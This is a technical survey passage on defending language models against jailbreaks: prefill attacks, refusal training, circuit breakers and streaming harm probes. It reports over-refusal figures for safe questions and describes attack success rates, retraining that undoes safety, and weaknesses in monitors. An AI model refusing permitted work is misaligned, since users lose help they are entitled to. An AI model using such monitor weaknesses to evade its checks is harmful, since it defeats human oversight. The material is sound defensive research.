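### The pull of the text so far

Kwon also tested the tendency to continue by blocking the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking a similar amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead resulted in 1% refusals and harmful content in 50% of answers.

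The same intervention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, and from 68% to 30% in a base model with 7 billion parameters. These models have no safety training for a prefill to suppress, so the prefill must work largely through ordinary continuation of the text. When the prefill's influence weakens, the chat model sometimes refuses because of its safety training. But it still failed to refuse about three quarters of the time, so direct attention to the prefill is only part of the explanation.

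In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the competing tendencies to continue and to refuse in individual attention heads. They studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B under an attack that exploits the tendency to continue. In Llama 2, multiplying the output of one "continuation head" by five raised the attack's success rate from 16.0% to 53.9%. Amplifying three "safety heads" lowered it to 4.4%.

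Deng and colleagues called a head a continuation head if switching it off made the attack less successful, and a safety head if doing so made the attack more successful. These names are therefore only limited evidence of what the heads do. A continuation head, for example, might help the model follow instructions in general. Deng and colleagues also limited answers to 32 tokens, so their experiment covers only the start of a response.

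Deng and colleagues' most informative result comes from the reply inversion task, in which a model says whether an instruction could cause harm. Switching off Llama 2's safety heads cut its detection of harmful instructions from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads contribute to recognition. In Qwen2.5, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them by a factor of five cut detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. The team attributes this drop to Qwen refusing the instruction instead of assessing it. The path from recognition to refusal may therefore differ between models, so the same repair may not work for all of them.

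### Training a model to refuse partway through

Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety training beyond the opening of a response. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text was just the refusal. The other half, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions.

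| Attack | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. A model can learn to abandon a harmful answer, but this training doesn't use the harm signal. The model could learn to refuse when the preceding text contains a harmful request and a few sentences of compliance, without using that signal.

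Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that what a model learns from refusal training depends partly on where the harmful text appears. They trained Llama 2 on refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens at the start of an answer. When they tested it with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, also at the start, attacks succeeded 3.8% to 20.9% of the time. When the harmful passage came later, after the model had begun to refuse, attacks succeeded 18.4% to 34.3% of the time. Training on harmful passages at varied positions reduced that rate to between 2.7% and 5.9%. If recognising harm were enough to trigger a refusal, position should have mattered less.

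Deng and colleagues used their attention heads to build a defence. For each new token, the software runs the model three times and combines the vocabulary scores:

z = z_base + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

Here z_safety comes from a run with amplified safety heads, z_continuation comes from a run with amplified continuation heads, and α sets the strength of the correction. A copy of the model was then trained to imitate the corrected output in a single run. On one benchmark, this copy cut attack success from 26% to 9% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 8% in Qwen2.5. Ordinary refusal training cut it to 8% in Llama 2 and 18% in Qwen2.5, but it also lowered Qwen2.5's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 59.2%, while the copy scored 71.9%. The comparison does not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may come from refusing harmless requests.

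### Circuit breakers

*Circuit breakers*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, aim to disrupt the computation that leads to a harmful answer, and do not depend on linking recognition to refusal. As Chua and colleagues describe the method, training reroutes the hidden states of harmful content into an orthogonal space, away from the states the original model would have produced.

Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on their two main models. The method worked well on Llama 3.1 8B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B, even after they added more training and tried other layers. The poor result on Qwen may be due more to the settings than to the method.

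### How HARC trains a model

Chua and colleagues' own method, *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), attempts the connection directly. It measures the harm signal at the last token of the instruction and the refusal signal at the template token that follows, in each case as the cosine between the hidden state and the corresponding direction. For a harmful request, the *hinge loss* is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

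Each term is zero once its cosine reaches 0.5. A harmful request with p_harm = 0.3 and p_ref = −0.1 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and training reduces the loss by raising both values. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes any positive value down to zero. HARC applies the same losses to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the two response-side directions.

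The method chooses layers where harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart. It scores each layer by multiplying four numbers:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(harm in the prompt, harm in the answer)| × |cos(refusal in the prompt, refusal in the answer)|

A layer scores highly only if the harm and refusal directions differ at both positions and each stays similar from prompt to answer. Training starts with the two best layers and expands to four (layers 25 to 28 in Llama) over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps. Because training changes the hidden states, the software recomputes the directions every 200 steps and mixes the new ones with the old at a ratio of 3 to 7.

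The method also uses two other losses. One trains the model to write a refusal after each harmful request. The other, weighted ten times as heavily, is a KL divergence that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Training changes only a small set of added parameters, about 1% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### HARC's results

Chua and colleagues tested the models on four attacks, which use persuasion, rewrite the request, place it in nested fiction or disguise it as code. The table also shows the share of safe XSTest questions that each model refused. The ordinary refusal training used the same data as HARC.

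| Model | Training | Mean attack score | Code obfuscation | Safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9 |
| | Refusal training | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3 |
| | HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1 |
| | Refusal training | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7 |
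| | HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6 |

Chua and colleagues call the attack score an attack success rate, but their appendix defines it as a rescaled judge rating, (mean rating − 1)/4, where ratings run from 1 to 5. By that definition, Llama's average rating fell from 2.72 to 1.37. All of HARC's scores for these two models are whole hundredths, while the other methods have scores such as 0.037, which cannot be a share of 100 answers. This may only be rounding, but if HARC's scores are shares of successful attacks, they measure something different from the other methods' scores.

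Average performance on general ability tests hardly changed. HARC also reduced the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen 2.5 72B. However, these larger models refused more often on a second over-refusal benchmark, with refusals rising from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

HARC helped least against code obfuscation in the smaller models. Chua and colleagues suggest that the loss has little effect when a hidden state is nearly perpendicular to the directions. This cannot be right as stated, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. A more likely explanation is that the training data included few or no requests disguised as code, so the loss rarely or never applied to them. Their broader point still holds, because strengthening a link to refusal cannot help if the model does not recognise the harm. *Fail-Closed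 Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that training more refusal-related features may widen the range of content a model treats as harmful.

The four attacks tested do not include prefills, the case in which a model most clearly needs to refuse after a harmful start, or *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Chua and colleagues did test an attacker who can retrain the model, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to return Llama to its original behaviour. Ordinary refusal training was about as easy to undo, while circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues attribute both HARC's weakness to retraining and its small effect on general ability to the narrow set of directions it changes.

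### Does the harm signal cause the new refusals?

HARC includes ordinary refusal training, so its success alone does not show that the harm signal now drives refusal. Chua and colleagues added HARC's components one at a time and tested each version on three of the four attacks.

| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: safe questions refused (%) | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: safe questions refused (%) |
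|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
| With prompt-side coupling | 0.120 | 3.9 | 0.147 | 5.7 |
| With response-side coupling | 0.113 | 7.8 | 0.217 | 10.4 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

Refusal training without the KL term is a poor comparison for over-refusal because nothing in it preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that such training also teaches models to refuse when they see harmless cues that happen to appear in harmful requests. HARC leads to fewer refusals of safe questions than plain refusal training does, and adding the KL term accounts for about 85% of that reduction in Llama and 78% in Qwen.

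Training on refusal text with the KL term is the fairer baseline. It achieves about 70% of HARC's reduction in the attack score for Llama and half of it for Qwen. Adding the coupling losses roughly halves the remaining score, so they contribute something beyond ordinary refusal training.

The case for training at both positions is weaker. Prompt-side coupling alone protects Llama against attacks as well as full HARC does, and protects Qwen slightly better. Chua and colleagues justify adding the response-side loss by saying it reduces over-refusal, but compared with prompt-side coupling alone, the reduction on Llama is about one XSTest question. On Qwen it is seven or eight questions, measured in a single training run.

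The training data also fit poorly with the observation that inspired the method. Chua and colleagues wanted to use the harm signal that appears while a model writes a harmful answer, but paired the harmful training requests with refusals. As they describe it, the response-side loss therefore strengthens both signals while the model writes a refusal. The model gets no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has started.

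The loss also does not make refusal depend on the harm signal. It has two separate terms, and each depends on whether the researchers labelled the request harmful. Training could lower the refusal term by using any feature that distinguishes requests labelled harmful from the rest. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. They found that the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar after training, but training both signals on the same labels could produce that similarity without one causing the other.

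A control that trains only the refusal direction would show whether the harm term matters. A more direct test would start both HARC and the baseline trained with refusal text and KL partway through the same harmful answers, then strengthen or remove the harm signal in each. If HARC connects recognition to refusal, changing the signal should affect refusals more in the HARC model than in the baseline. Chua and colleagues report neither experiment. Their results show that training hidden states can improve on training with refusal text alone, but not that the model refuses because it has recognised what it is writing.

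## How is a probe trained to score every token?

Training a model to refuse partway through an answer only partly works, so developers also build separate monitors that can stop the answer. A streaming monitor has to score every prefix of a response (the text up to each token), but most safety datasets label only whole responses. A harmful response usually starts harmlessly, perhaps with a greeting or some background, and the label does not show where the harm begins.

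### Why one label per response is not enough

The simplest method copies the response's label onto each of its tokens and trains the probe on all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain the problem with two responses that share a harmless opening. One goes on to give harmful content and the other stays harmless, so the same opening appears once with each label. If the probe gives the opening a probability p of being harmful, its average loss there is

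loss = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. As a forecast this is sensible, because half the responses that begin this way turn out to be harmful. But a monitor that has to decide whether harmful text has already appeared should score the opening near 0.

A developer could instead train the probe only on the last token, where the label is correct. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Kelp* that such a probe learns to score only the last token correctly, and that its training doesn't control the scores it gives earlier tokens.

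Those scores matter because one flag is usually enough to end a response. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming monitor that needs no token labels, counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. Under this rule, even a very low error rate per token can stop many harmless responses. If each token of a harmless 1,000-token response had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the response would have an almost 10% chance of being flagged. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores.

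### Finding where the harm starts

One solution is to create the missing labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba. For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write continuations, and a classifier judges each completed response. The prefix becomes a candidate for a harmful label if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or "controversial", a middle category for content that some policies would allow. In a pilot study, this threshold agreed well with human annotations.

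Continuations alone can put the boundary too early, because a model may go on to write something harmful even when the prefix is harmless. A second language model reads only the prefix and judges whether it is unsafe as it stands. The boundary is the first token at which both tests flag the prefix as unsafe. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and the earlier ones are labelled safe.

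With these labels, training can use an ordinary loss averaged over all tokens. To prevent isolated false alarms, the monitor flags a response only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tested it on 813 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token fell within that sentence.

On seven English benchmarks of response safety, the three sizes of the monitor had average F1 scores of 79.2% to 81.8%. Versions that read the complete response before judging it scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher. Both sets of averages use the better of two settings on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic.

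The monitor can also trigger a retry. In one test, when the monitor flagged the output, the software went back to an earlier point and had the model try again, up to five times. Qwen3 4B's share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

The labelling takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a single 500-token response would need 5,000 continuations, and the classifier must judge each one. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads the text, not a probe on the model it protects. A developer could still train a probe on the same kind of labels.

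### Labelling only the start and the end

*Kelp*, also from Alibaba, is a probe on the protected model's hidden states. Its training replaces the missing token labels with an assumption about how harmful responses unfold. The loss pushes the first 10 tokens of every response towards "harmless" and the last 10 towards the response's label. For the tokens in between, one penalty discourages frequent changes in the score, and another discourages drops in the estimated harm once it has risen.

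The assumption that harm never decreases as a response continues suits a monitor that judges the whole response so far. SafeProbing missed the harm in one answer when it checked after a closing paragraph about prevention. *Kelp* would train its probe to keep flagging that answer to the end.

To help with this, the probe has a memory that it updates at every token. For each number in the memory, the main step is

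new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new evidence

Here g is a value between 0 and 1 that the probe computes from the current token and the old memory. If the old memory is 0.2 and the new evidence is 0.9, the memory rises to 0.55 when g = 0.5 and to 0.27 when g = 0.1. The probe can therefore learn to react quickly to strong evidence and slowly to weak evidence.

Li and colleagues add a step that they describe as a way to anticipate rising risk. It extends the latest change in the memory, but during use it adds only 1/2048 of that change, so it can hardly affect the result.

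The main weakness of this training is that it gives the probe little information about where the harm begins. A response that turns harmful at its 50th token and one that turns harmful at its 400th have the same targets at the start and end. The probe has to learn where the harm begins from what the hidden states have in common across many responses.

Li and colleagues' dataset has 268,000 labelled pairs of requests and responses. The responses come from ten open models, so that a probe's test data come from the model it protects. This is an advantage over the data behind Zhang and colleagues' header probe, whose harmful examples apparently came from one jailbroken GPT model. Li and colleagues report that *Kelp* scored 15.61% higher on average F1 than the best earlier method when a single flagged token counted as a detection. They changed both the probe's design and its loss, so we can't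 tell from this figure how much the loss contributed.

### Smoothing and weighting in Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 version includes a linear probe that learns from whole-response labels without any assumption about the first or last tokens. At each token t it computes the usual score, z_t = w·h_t + b, but here h_t joins the hidden states from all the model's layers into one long list. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary probe training. The first replaces each score with the average of the latest M scores:

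m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

The second change gives the tokens different weights in the loss:

a_t = exp(m_t / T) / Σ exp(m_s / T)

loss = Σ a_t × CE(y, sigmoid(m_t))

Both sums run over every position that has a full window, indexed by s in the first sum and t in the second. CE is the cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a harmful response (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one (y = 0). The *temperature* T controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The main experiments used M = 16 and T = 1.

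Suppose a response has eight tokens, the window covers three of them, and the monitor stops the response when the average exceeds 1. The table shows the weights for T = 1.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | −4 | −4 | 3 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three-token average | – | – | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −2.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Weight in the loss (%) | – | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 90.5 |

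Without averaging, the monitor would stop at token 3 because of one isolated spike. Averaging delays the stop until token 8, the third token of the sustained run. A rule that required two consecutive scores above 1, like the one in Qwen3Guard-Stream, would also not be triggered by the spike and would stop at token 7.

Averaging delays detection, and a longer window delays it more. If harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones score 3, a 16-token average first exceeds 1 at the 12th harmful token. When the monitor is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number. They did not try this running average in training.

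With these weights, low scores on the shared opening add almost nothing to the loss for a harmful response. If the response in the table is harmful, its weighted loss is 0.14, compared with 1.37 if all six averages count equally. If it is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.82 instead of 0.76, and nearly all of it comes from the false alarm at token 8. Training therefore pushes the probe to give a high score at some point in a harmful response but at no point in a harmless one, which matches a rule that stops at the first flag.

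However, this loss does not reward early detection. A probe that gave high scores only in the last sentence of every harmful response would do well on it. The evaluation does not reward early detection either, because it counts an attack as blocked if the monitor flags the response at any point, even if most of the harmful text has already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

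They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had paid to attack its earlier defences. Every version of the probe used a threshold that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, the public collection of real chats. The version with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did two losses based on the highest score so far. One of those losses can be hard to train with because only the highest-scoring token affects the update.

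### A plain average early in training

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, describe a similar method from the Chinese company Ant Group. They argue that Anthropic's weights can cause trouble at the start of training, when a token may score highly by chance and then dominate the loss. Their weights use the probe's probability p_t instead of its raw score:

a_t = exp(β × p_t / T) / Σ exp(β × p_s / T)

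β = min(1, standard deviation of p / c)

The constant c sets how much the probabilities must vary before the weighting takes full effect. When the probabilities are all similar, β is close to 0 and the loss is nearly a plain average over the tokens. As the probe learns to tell tokens apart, β rises towards 1 and high-scoring tokens get more weight.

Suppose T and c are both 0.1. Early in training, the probabilities might lie between 0.48 and 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then β is 0.1, and the largest weight is about 4% above the smallest. Later, when the probabilities are widely spread, β is 1, and a token with probability 0.95 gets about 8,100 times the weight of one with probability 0.05.

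The benefit of this safeguard depends on how training begins, because β depends on how much the probabilities vary and not on whether they are correct. An untrained probe whose scores happened to vary widely would get the full weighting at once. A probe that starts with all its scores near zero would have nearly equal weights under Anthropic's formula too, so β would add little.

SingProbe's training data may matter as much as its loss. Wang and colleagues showed that probes for harmful requests can rely on trigger words and phrasing. To reduce this reliance, Cui and colleagues generated harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. They also paired harmful prompts with both harmful answers and refusals, so the probe could not classify a response from the request alone. The probe also scores the user's intent and the risk that the answer contains false claims.

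### Comparing the methods on one model

Cui and colleagues compared four ways of training a probe on Ling-3.0-flash, Ant's own 124-billion-parameter model. All four versions used the same data and probe design, so the differences should come from the training method. The table also includes Qwen3Guard-Stream in its stricter setting, which counts controversial content as unsafe. The F1 scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the AUROC figures are averages over three. Two of those three are versions of SingStreamBench, which Ant built to test when monitors react.

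| Method | Response F1 (%) | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label on every token, plain average | 85.4 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ weighting | 86.5 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 86.3 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 87.3 | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 84.9 | 0.964 | 0.889 |

Response AUROC uses the highest score in each response. Token AUROC compares individual harmful and harmless tokens, so it better measures whether the monitor reacts at the right point.

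Even a probe trained with the plain average does surprisingly well. It learns to score shared openings too high, but harmful passages can still score higher, so a suitable threshold can separate the two. Weighting mainly improves the timing. It raises token AUROC from 0.923 to 0.948, which removes about a third of the remaining error.

SingProbe's weighting is barely better than Anthropic's at locating harm, with unrounded averages of 0.9481 and 0.9478. Anthropic's weighting did slightly better on the larger version of SingStreamBench. SingProbe leads by 0.8 points in F1, but ordinary variation between training runs could explain that difference. *Kelp* has the highest response AUROC of the four training methods but the lowest token AUROC. One would expect this from a loss that specifies the label at the end of a response but not where the harm begins.

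Ant reproduced the two rival methods and adapted them to its own probe design, so the table compares training methods, not the systems that Anthropic and Alibaba built. The small gap between SingProbe and Anthropic's weighting is still fairly convincing, because Ant had a reason to find a larger one.

All four probes had a false positive rate of 0.01% on responses to five harmless datasets. But those datasets consist mostly of maths problems, code and general questions, so the result is weak evidence of the false positive rate on harmless questions about chemistry or security.

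Cui and colleagues also let models write their own answers to three safety benchmarks while SingProbe monitored them. These answers had no labels, so they scored each of the four detectors against the majority vote of the other three. On Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe had an average accuracy of 96.4% but an F1 of only 64.5%, largely because few of the answers were harmful. That F1 was still the best of the four. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, its F1 was 47.3%, the worst of the four. Small differences between detectors mean little here because each was scored against a slightly different set of labels.

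### Which layers and what kind of probe

A probe can read one layer or several. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results with all layers, when about 1.4% of the attacks in their collection succeeded, and using fewer layers always made the probe worse. Cui and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their probe's response AUROC on streaming tests was 0.977 with only the final layer and 0.982 with three layers. Gains beyond three layers were marginal, so they use one layer each from the early, middle and late parts of the model.

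The two results are compatible. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, whereas Anthropic measured missed attacks at one strict threshold, where a small improvement on difficult cases can matter a lot. Anthropic's test also used deliberate attacks on a defended system, which are harder to recognise than most benchmark answers. The probe's design may also contribute, because a linear probe cannot make up for a missing layer by transforming the layers it reads.

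Anthropic's probe is linear and has about 188,000 weights for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. SingProbe passes the hidden states through a small attention step before its linear classifier and has 5.2 million parameters on Ling-3.0-flash. *Kelp*, which includes a memory, has 20 million parameters. These nonlinear designs can combine evidence from several tokens in ways that a moving average cannot.

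It is unclear whether nonlinear probes detect harm better. Cunningham and colleagues did not test one, and the comparison on Ling-3.0-flash gave every method the same attention step. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are also a reason to be cautious when interpreting the accuracy of larger probes.

Linear and nonlinear probes both add little overhead, so overhead is not a strong reason to prefer a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the 46-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Among the nonlinear probes, *Kelp* adds less than 0.5 milliseconds per token, and SingProbe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45% in tests with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Running SingProbe on the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%.

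### Adding a second, larger classifier

A monitor that can only stop a response must keep its false alarms very rare. Anthropic relaxes this requirement by using the probe as a first stage. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm from the probe then costs some computation but does not interrupt the user, so the threshold can be low enough to catch many more attacks. For these exchanges, the final score combines the two:

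z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe alone let through almost as few attacks as a Haiku 4.5 classifier with the same refusal rate on WildChat, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two blocked substantially more attacks than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combination on the same attacks they used to measure success. This inflates the result, but probably only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well.

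The combination works because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less similar than those of two classifiers of different sizes. This could be because the protected model's hidden states contain information that a classifier cannot easily get from the text, or because a linear probe and a fine-tuned language model would probably make different mistakes even if both read the same hidden states. Training a linear probe on the hidden states of another model reading the same exchanges would help to distinguish these explanations.

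The full system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic paid outside attackers to look for *high-risk vulnerabilities*, defined as attacks that obtain detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the system with three others that Anthropic tested and shows computation relative to the oldest design.

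| System | Computation | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and response | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050 |

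The large saving in computation comes partly from the probe, which sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive second-stage classifier. Much of the rest probably comes from more efficient classifiers, since an updated one had already cut the computation needed to check every exchange to about a third of its previous level.

The evidence on security is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe the system as the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier system, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of revealing one or none. Even at the oldest design's vulnerability rate, that chance would be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some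 of the questions and rewards between tests. More reassuringly, in about 1,700 hours of effort, nobody found an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first Constitutional Classifiers. The improvement is much smaller against their own version of that older design, which refused only 0.073%, and the two systems that classified the whole exchange without a probe refused less than the new one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. It includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower. The system also screens only for help with a few kinds of weapon, and a monitor for many kinds of harm would face far more borderline requests.

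## Can a probe warn before any harmful text appears?

A monitor that reacts to harmful text lets some of it through before it can stop the response. To avoid this, several groups have trained probes to predict harm from the request, the first token of the answer or a harmless opening. These probes do better than chance. But harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests, so a probe could predict many of them from the request without detecting anything about the text to come.

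### Three things a probe might predict

Suppose a user asks how to make a poison and the model refuses. A probe for harmful requests should give this case a high score, while a probe for compliance or for harmful text should give it a low one, because the text the model is about to write is harmless. A request for a soup recipe distinguishes the last two probes. The model complies and the text is harmless, so the compliance probe should give a high score and the harmful-text probe a low one.

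To show whether a probe predicts harmful answers or just detects harmful requests, a test must include some harmful requests that the model answers and some that it doesn't. If the model answers all of them, a probe that just detects harmful requests will also predict every harmful answer.

### Predicting before the first token

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built this distinction into their method, *SafeSwitch*. They sorted inputs to Llama 3.1 8B into safe requests, harmful requests that it refused and harmful requests that it answered. They reduced the hidden states to two dimensions and fitted two boundaries, one between safe and harmful requests and one between refused and answered ones. The groups were mixed in the early layers but separated in later layers, where the two boundaries became nearly perpendicular.

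Han and colleagues conclude that identifying harm and deciding whether to refuse are largely independent processes in the model. The angle between two lines in a two-dimensional projection is weak evidence for this, but it agrees with the low similarity that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

SafeSwitch has one probe for each question, both of them small neural networks, and multiplies their outputs:

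p(harmful response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the poison question scores 0.95 for harm and 0.1 for compliance, the product is about 0.1, but a jailbreak that raises the compliance score to 0.8 raises the product to 0.76. When the product is above 0.5, the software switches on an adjusted output layer that steers the model towards refusing with an explanation. Han and colleagues report an F1 above 90% for predicting harmful responses, and about 80% fewer harmful outputs on safety benchmarks.

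That F1 is more impressive if the model refused many of the harmful requests. If a test has 100 safe requests and 100 harmful ones, and the model answers 80 of the harmful ones, flagging every harmful request would give a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%, without predicting which requests the model will answer. If the model answered only 50 of them, the same rule would have an F1 of 67%, and the compliance probe would have much more room to improve on it.

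*Learning to Stay Safe* uses a simpler probe to protect a model's safety training during fine-tuning. A logistic regression reads the hidden state of the last input token and estimates the risk of a harmful response. Its AUROC exceeded 0.9 in every model family tested, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The risk score then sets the balance between two training losses:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on the training answer + β × KL divergence from the original model

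A higher risk score raises β, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour on that example. After ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, attack success was about 97%. Attack success was between 1.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive loss, and between 4.3% and 14.0% with a fixed penalty. In a variant of the method, a language model judges the answers to produce the risk score.

To raise β, the probe has to detect harm in the request, not predict the model's behaviour. A probe that accurately predicted behaviour would work badly because the original models complied with only 0.3% to 8.7% of these harmful requests, so it would rate nearly all the examples as safe. The probe may be able to detect harm from the request's wording alone. Probes on early layers had an AUROC of about 0.9, and *False Sense of Security* found that even first-layer probes can separate familiar datasets very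 accurately.

### Predicting after one token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *False Sense of Security*, tested a probe on the hidden states after the model's first generated token. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three language models judged each complete answer, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed. The probe had to predict that shared judgement.

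ForeSight compresses these states before classifying them. At each layer, it fits a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the numbers with the largest weights. It groups numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples and replaces each group with its average. It then gives more weight to layers that did well on validation data, joins the layers' averages into one list and passes the list to a small neural network. For Llama on one benchmark, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. Accuracy and F1 were about five points higher than when using all the numbers, or about four answers in a test set of 86.

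ForeSight's F1 ranged from 63.7% to 79.3% on Llama's answers and from 72.0% to 83.1% on Qwen3's. It had the highest published F1 in nine of ten comparisons, but some of these seem to mix two versions of F1. The likely error counts, worked out from the published F1 and accuracy figures, fit if ForeSight's F1 is the average of one score for harmful answers and one for harmless answers, while the F1 for Latent Guard, the detector from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, covers harmful answers only. When the averaged version is used for both, ForeSight's mean lead on Qwen3 shrinks from 28 points to 5, while its lead on Llama stays at about 11 points.

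The Qwen3 results also rest on very few harmful answers. On HarmEval, one of the five benchmarks, only 9 of Qwen3's 467 retained answers were harmful, and these were split between training and testing. The F1 of 83.1% there is consistent with a test set containing one harmful answer, with ForeSight catching it and raising one false alarm. The Llama results are more informative because 159 of Llama's 428 retained answers on HarmEval were harmful.

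### How much ForeSight learns from the request

All five benchmarks consist largely of harmful, toxic or jailbreak-related prompts, so ForeSight could not succeed just by separating dangerous requests from everyday ones. This makes its task harder than separating AdvBench from Alpaca. But the requests differ in topic, severity and phrasing, and a probe could learn which kinds the model tends to answer. Wang and colleagues found that some false alarms came from sensitive requests that received safe answers, and suggest that the early hidden states may overemphasise the risk in the request.

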